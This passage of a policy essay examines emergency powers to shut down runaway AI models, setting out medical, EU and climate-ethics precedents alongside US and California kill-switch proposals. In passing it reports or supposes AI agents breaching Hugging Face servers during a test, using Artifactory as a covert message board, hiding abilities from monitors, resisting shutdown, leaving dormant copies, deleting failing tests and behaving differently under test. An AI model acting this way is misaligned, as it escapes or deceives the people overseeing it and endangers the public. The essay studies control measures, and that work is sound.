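Gardiner would ask whether such reasoning shows what he calls **moral corruption**, which is distorting moral discussion to serve our own ends. He thinks climate change makes people especially prone to it because emissions cross borders and no government controls them all, because one generation can pass the burden to the next, and because philosophers have no good theory of how to handle either problem. People who benefit from delay will then accept weak arguments for it, and may sincerely believe them.

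AI companies face a similar temptation, while no single government controls them all and nobody has a settled theory of the risks. The difference in timing weakens the temptation a little, because an executive who expects a catastrophe within ten years also expects to be affected by it and can't easily leave the harm to later generations. But the companies would profit before the catastrophe, and most of the people at risk will never own shares in them.

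There is evidence of mixed motives. Futurism pointed out that a general pause in June would have preserved Anthropic's lead. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts suggest that the companies' safety warnings help them influence regulation and attract investors. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the complaint more bluntly: "you want the government to save us from... you", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

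Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere.

However, a company that only wanted an excuse would probably avoid choices that hurt its business, and Anthropic has made some. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Amodei listed several, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US defence department. Amodei's critic, Nathan Calvin, had listed steps that speed up the race, such as $500 billion in deals for computing power. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

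Outsiders can't easily establish a company's motives, but they can ask when its argument would stop applying. A company that justifies its actions by pointing to less careful rivals should be able to name the point at which it would stop even if they continued. Anthropic's old promise to pause named such a point. Kaplan may be right that keeping the promise would have achieved little while others raced ahead, but dropping it also removed one of the best ways for outsiders to judge whether the company was making the argument sincerely or because it was convenient.

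Even if Anthropic is right to stay in the race, it and its rivals have extra duties because they helped to create the danger. Admitting outside evaluators is a useful and inexpensive start. Compensation would cost far more, since Amodei estimates that one botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers would have to set the money aside in advance, because a company may lose most of its value once its model has taken over the internet.

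## Conditions for allowing an unverified measure

Setting money aside in advance is one condition people might attach to a dangerous measure. Doctors, regulators and climate ethicists have written longer lists of conditions for acting before the usual checks are complete. Their rules show what careful people ask for when they think about an emergency before it happens, though none of them had a runaway AI model in mind.

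### Rules in medicine, European law and climate ethics

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its rules in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic. They cover what it calls monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions. Doctors may offer a patient an unproven treatment outside a trial if:

1. no proven effective treatment exists;
2. researchers cannot start clinical studies immediately;
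3. there is preliminary evidence that the treatment is safe and works, at least from laboratory or animal studies, and a qualified scientific committee favours its use after weighing the risks and benefits;
4. the country's authorities and a qualified ethics committee have approved it;
5. there are enough resources to keep the risks as low as possible;
6. the patient gives informed consent; and
7. doctors monitor the results and share them promptly with other doctors and scientists.

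A 2022 revision kept this approach and grouped the conditions under four headings: justification, ethical and regulatory oversight, consent, and contribution to evidence. It also stressed that doctors should move to a proper trial as soon as they can, as they did in the Congo with the PALM trial. Otherwise, an emergency could become a reason never to run a trial.

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets the American rules for emergency use authorisation. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA may then authorise a product if the disease is serious or life-threatening, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. Normal approval has a much higher standard, requiring substantial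 evidence that a drug is effective. An authorisation lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it. Hydroxychloroquine met the lower standard in March 2020, but the FDA reviewed it again and found in June that it no longer did, which limited the damage from the low standard.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a high-risk AI system, such as a safety component in an electricity network, normally has to go through a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses it. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority permit a specific system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment without undue delay.

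Police and civil protection authorities may use the system first and request permission during or after its use in an urgent case, such as a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it produced.

Under Article 46, the authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, so the article relaxes the timing of the procedure but not the standard. The article covers AI systems, so it might apply to a program that chose which data centres to cut off, but not to a minister's order to cut them off. Police can discard a list of suspects that a program should not have produced, but a power cut can't be undone that way.

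*The Tollgate Principles for the Governance of Geoengineering*, by Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière (2018), proposes ten conditions for climate engineering. Legitimate bodies should make decisions on behalf of everyone in the world, future generations and the natural environment. They should notify and consult the people materially affected, and arrange policy so that nations and generations can trust them and hold them to account. Governance should become more robust at each stage from advanced research to deployment.

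The technique must be technically feasible and reasonably predictable within the time available. A climate policy that includes it must be socially and ecologically better than the other available policies, and must protect basic interests such as human rights. The policy must also respect general ethical norms, such as justice, and ecological ones, such as precaution.

These principles are much stricter than the medical rules. A drug with good results in monkeys might satisfy the WHO, but the effects of an electromagnetic pulse could not be "reasonably predictable" if nobody can know them without setting one off. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, but no body has a mandate to represent future generations worldwide, and nobody could set one up within hours. The principles are therefore more useful to a government with ten years to prepare than to an official with an hour. But they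 deal with harm that spreads to everyone, whereas the medical rules assume a patient who can consent or refuse. In this respect, the cut-off order is closer to the climate case than to the medical one.

### The American shutdown proposals of 2026

American politicians proposed several emergency powers over AI in the second half of 2026, but none had become law by early December. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a way to slow or stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

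The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and brought their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

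An incident is covered if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct nobody intended, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last condition is very broad, since a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished arguably meets it. But the rule is too narrow in requiring that the incident has already occurred, because the secretary could not act on excellent evidence that a model was about to escape.

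The bill also covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the best-known incident of the year. Its text is dated 13 July, before the breach was disclosed, which may explain the gap. Lawyers could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, but the sponsors would do better to rewrite the definition of a covered incident.

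The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then audits compliance and reports to Congress. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The order stays in force meanwhile, though the company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill does not make orders expire or expressly require a company to test its shutdown mechanism. The compliance audit would not establish whether the order helped.

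In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The AI Emergency Button Act leaves the decision to companies. Its sponsor, Republican senator John Kennedy, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that its developer controls. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Republican senator Rand Paul objected. Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Republican congressman Tom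 Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September.

A company can stop its own model faster than a government can, and usually knows more about the model. But being able to stop a model doesn't help if the people in charge see no reason to do it. When OpenAI's staff found agents using Artifactory as a message board, they could have stopped the test but decided not to.

California has gone furthest in describing how an order would end. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the executive order Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 did not impose this requirement either. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Jefferson Public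 Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the power proposed in the recommendations Newsom released on 18 November. State officials could halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive sufficient measure and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

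The power would also be a fallback for when the developer cannot or will not contain the danger, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a requirement that large developers demonstrate they can shut down their models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would need verified protocols for containing risks.

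These are recommendations, and the state has no such power yet. Newsom said on 23 November that the administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. Legislators could start proposing bills on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly once he takes office.

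The federal SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026), Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promised due process for companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the bill as a discussion draft that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and says most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, much of it would not apply until summer 2028.

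Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes California's "emergency" standard and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" standard for leaving the decision to judgement without stating what evidence would be enough. This is fair, but a measurable trigger can delay action. A threshold of ten deaths would make it clear when an official should act, but would prevent action until ten people had died. A better trigger might combine a general standard with examples, such as a model copying itself to servers that its developer does not control.

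### No better option, and some evidence of benefit

All these rules require, in some form, that no better option exist. The WHO requires that there be no proven treatment, the FDA no approved alternative, and California no less restrictive measure. The lesser evil argument supports this condition, since it can justify a measure only if it is the best available option.

Defenders and opponents of emergency deployment both accept the condition but disagree about how hard to look for milder options. Opponents such as Gardiner suspect that people stop looking once they have found the drastic option they wanted. Defenders answer that the search can last longer than the emergency. In a fast crisis, officials will probably consider only the options already written down, so a good list of milder ones, with the time each takes to work, is more useful than a rule requiring careful thought.

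The evidence of benefit need not be strong. In the earlier example, the cut-off order was better than doing nothing if it had more than a 40 per cent chance of working. Defenders add that nobody can have strong evidence about the first emergency of its kind. Opponents can reply that hydroxychloroquine also looked promising as a COVID-19 treatment before trials showed that it did not reduce deaths.

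A reasonable minimum for AI would be evidence equivalent to the WHO's animal studies, such as a successful cut-off at one site, or a test on an isolated network against a model that researchers had released there. A newly written, untested program would not qualify. In a fast crisis, officials may accept a confident engineer's word in place of a test. The WHO's scientific committee exists partly to prevent this, and two on-call engineers who did not build the measure could fill that role on a smaller scale.

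### The smallest and most reversible step first

The Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider graduated measures, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. Quasi-option value supports this approach, because a small, reversible step lets people learn while keeping their other options.

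A measure's size does not determine whether it can be reversed. Operators can reconnect 200 sites after disconnecting them for ten minutes, which is a large step, but they cannot undo the small step of erasing the only record of what a model did. It is therefore sensible for the Act to make companies preserve the model and its records.

The main objection to starting with a small step is that it warns an adversary. Suppose that sending the full order at once has a 60 per cent chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise kill 3,000 people, and that the order itself kills 30. The expected number of deaths is 30 + 0.4 × 3,000, or 1,230. Alternatively, the authorities could first cut off ten sites that no hospital uses. This harms nobody and has a 25 per cent chance of ending the attack, but if it fails, it warns the copies that the full order is coming.

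If the warning reduces the full order's chance of working to 30 per cent, starting small leads to an expected 0.75 × (30 + 0.7 × 3,000), or about 1,598 deaths, so the authorities should send the full order at once. If the chance falls only to 50 per cent, starting small is better, with about 1,148 expected deaths. The two plans lead to the same expected deaths when the later order still has about a 46 per cent chance of working. California's wording can cover this case, because a small step that would ruin the larger one is not *sufficient* to remove the threat. Officials would still have to guess how well the copies could react.

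### Who has the authority

The main argument for requiring a legitimate decision-maker is that people who put others' lives at risk should be answerable to them. Another argument is the unilateralist's curse, since a second person who has to agree will stop many mistakes. The proposals assign the decision to very different parties: a cabinet secretary, state officials, or the company that built the model.

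Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, under which only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

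One argument for such limits is that presidents might abuse a broader power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the policy researcher Charlie Bullock as observing that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest provisions for a president to turn against a disfavoured AI company. The order of 12 June gave Anthropic no specific reasons, which makes this worry more than theoretical. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic is more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce the rules against anyone. Anthropic certainly has an interest in being hard to shut down.

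Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has caused damage on that scale. This is a weak reason to think the thresholds are too high, because an emergency power should be rare and the draft depends on foreseeable harm, not past harm. Speed is a greater problem, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to gain wide access, and a court hearing can easily take longer. But judges approve urgent search warrants by telephone at night, and a duty judge for AI emergencies would be cheap.

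Another solution, found in Article 46, is to act first and seek permission immediately afterwards. This works well for reversible measures, but it would make no sense for an electromagnetic pulse, because a court that disapproved could not restore the transformers. A company should therefore be free to pause its own agents without asking anyone, while a cut-off order should need at least two officials and a prompt review by a judge. Irreversible measures should need approval beforehand, even if that causes some delay.

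### Monitoring and time limits

Monitoring lets people stop a measure that is failing, and its results are the only benefit that later generations get from a bad decision. Opponents value monitoring because it exposes mistakes, and defenders need it to show that the measure worked. Monitoring is hard in an AI emergency because the measure may disable the monitors. An internet shutdown, for example, also stops the network traffic that would have shown whether copies of the AI were still active. Before a shutdown, the authorities need to decide who will telephone the hospitals every hour and what news from them would end it.

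Time limits guard against mistaken emergencies and officials growing used to a new power. The Kill Switch Act has no time limit. California would end an order once the imminent danger had passed, which is sensible but hard to apply to an adversary that hides, because officials who find no copies of it may have eliminated them all or may have missed dormant ones.

Gruetzemacher gives the best argument against a fixed expiry date. Containment only holds a runaway system in place, so if people lift it before removing the threat, they are back where they started. A contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and an order that lapsed automatically after a day could release the system it was meant to stop.

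A short, renewable time limit seems the best compromise. The order might lapse after six hours unless the person who signed it gives fresh reasons and somebody else agrees. Renewal can become a formality, as it often does with emergency laws, but someone still has to ask every six hours how the patients are doing. That matters because the harm may not grow steadily, and a hospital that can manage on paper records for an afternoon may be in serious trouble by the second night.

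### Disclosure and compensation

People cannot challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and Gardiner's complaint about opaque lesser evil arguments applies strongly to orders officials give in secret. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress, but it also exempts companies' submissions of nonpublic information from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model escaped could help another model escape. The law could still require a public summary within, say, 30 days.

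Warning people beforehand is harder. A hospital with an hour's notice can print its drug charts, but if copies of a model are reading hospital email, they will see an emailed warning too. The authorities could telephone instead, but that is slower and reaches fewer people, so they might reasonably decide to warn only the ten hospitals most at risk.

Compensation rests on the idea that a justified act can still infringe someone's right. The United States has a compensation programme for people seriously injured by emergency drugs and vaccines. It usually requires them to file a claim within a year of treatment, and it has rejected most of the COVID-19 claims it has decided. The text of the Kill Switch Act includes fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that defy an order, but no compensation for patients injured by the order.

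Defenders may worry that the threat of lawsuits would make officials hesitate while an attack spreads. A fund that AI developers finance in advance, and that pays without proof of fault, would address that concern. It should also cover people injured by the attack, because if an attack and a shutdown both disrupt a hospital on the same day, nobody may be able to tell which one killed a particular patient. The family should not have to prove it.

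### Consent from people who cannot refuse

Medical rules depend heavily on consent, because a patient can refuse an experimental drug without preventing anyone else from taking it. A data-centre shutdown affects everyone who depends on the data centre, so one person cannot refuse it without also preventing it for everyone else.

Requiring everyone to consent would amount to forbidding the measure. If 10,000 people each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of consenting, the chance that all of them would consent is about 1 in 22,000. Defenders of emergency deployment correctly point out that nobody consented to the attack, or to the authorities' decision to let it continue. But deploying the measure and letting the attack continue are not equivalent, since most people think the state needs a better reason to kill than to fail to rescue.

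Some philosophers appeal to what people would accept if they did not know how the decision would affect them. Suppose the country has 10 million people, the attack would kill 3,000, and an order certain to stop it would kill 30. Someone who did not know which person in the country they were would have a 1 in 3,333 chance of dying if the authorities did nothing and about a 1 in 333,000 chance if they sent the order. Almost everyone in that position would want the order sent.

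The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. The patient whose hospital has its own generators but keeps its records in a distant data centre knows her own situation, and she would be safer without the order. It would be dishonest to tell her that she had agreed to it. The calculation is a good reason to think the order fair, but it cannot replace her consent.

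Emergency medicine has a more practical approach. Since 1996, American rules have allowed some research on patients who are too ill to consent, such as people in cardiac arrest, when existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The researchers must consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and results, and have an independent committee monitor the data. They must also have reason to expect that taking part could directly benefit the patients. A cut-off order could meet every requirement except the last, because some of the patients it endangers would gain nothing from it.

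A government can come closest to obtaining consent by passing a law in advance, after hospitals and patients' groups have had a chance to object. It can also offer partial exits, such as a register of sites that an order must leave running unless someone finds copies there. Neither option is available to people abroad, who may depend on the same servers but have no vote in the country that sends the order. Most of the people at risk from a global measure, such as a pulse or an internet shutdown, would be in that position. Opponents are right that this counts heavily against such measures, and a defender would need to show far more than a small advantage in expected lives.

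### The data-centre order under these conditions

In the original example, sending the order to every site immediately, with no exemptions or end date, would fail several of the conditions. Nobody has compared the order with milder options or tried it at even one site, and a smaller step might work.

With another hour, the authorities could write a much better order. Engineers could try it at one site and call the largest hospitals, and the authorities could then exempt the servers that keep patients alive. The order could lapse after six hours unless two officials renewed it. If the engineers had good reason to think that even one trial would alert the copies, the authorities might be justified in skipping it, but they would then be relying on whatever evidence they already had.

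The government can meet some conditions after the attack is over. It can publish its reasons a week later and compensate families a month later, provided the law already obliges it to. Before using the measure, however, it must look for a better option and have evidence of benefit, because no later inquiry can make a reckless guess reasonable.

Legal authority would be a problem in both countries that have debated such powers. Sobel told the British parliament that ministers have no such last-resort power. The Kill Switch Act would let the American government give orders to the company that operates a model, but in the example the copies are on other people's servers, which that company does not control. California's recommendations also focus on developers. A government could therefore pass one of these laws and still lack clear power to cut off the data centres hosting the copies.

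### Testing and rehearsing beforehand

Much of what goes wrong in a fast crisis does so because people didn't prepare for it beforehand. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies lacked a common framework for such incidents. There was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

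They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write down how an incident moves from routine handling to an emergency, hold regular exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider making incident reports mandatory, and should protect employees who report problems. Some of this has since reached the proposed laws. California's recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which is still far longer than the Hugging Face attack took.

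Ordinary businesses are not ready either. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has a reason to publish alarming figures, but the result is plausible because few firms test an emergency procedure until something has gone wrong.

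Rehearsal can improve a measure a great deal. If fixing the faults found in drills raised the order's chance of success at each of 200 sites from 99 to 99.9 per cent, its chance of succeeding at all of them would rise from about 13 to about 82 per cent. A drill might also reveal that a children's hospital depends on a data centre that planners had overlooked. Operators could begin with a ten-minute drill at one site at a quiet hour, with extra staff on the hospital wards, and then try ten sites together.

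Gruetzemacher argues that societies should also become more resilient to the effects of containment, for example by strengthening food and medicine supplies and adding spare power capacity. Decision-makers are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. He thinks credible preparations might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. That would depend on the system weighing its chances cautiously, and there is little evidence that it would.

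The same preparations could make officials too willing to use the measure. A cut-off that had worked smoothly in six drills might start to look like an ordinary tool, and Gardiner's warning that big projects tend to get finished would apply to it. Conditions on its use therefore need to be in place before the mechanism works well. The mechanism is also a target. The Indian Express (2026) reports concerns that hackers could take over a kill switch and that future agents might learn to dismantle one by sharing information. Drills help defenders find such weaknesses, but they also show an observant adversary how the procedure works, so operators should keep some details offline and vary them.

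Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in normal use. A successful drill is therefore better evidence about the operators, the cables and the hospitals than about a model that is trying to survive. The result also goes out of date, so a sensible rule would require developers to repeat the test whenever they deployed a substantially more capable model, and the mechanism would count as unverified until they had.
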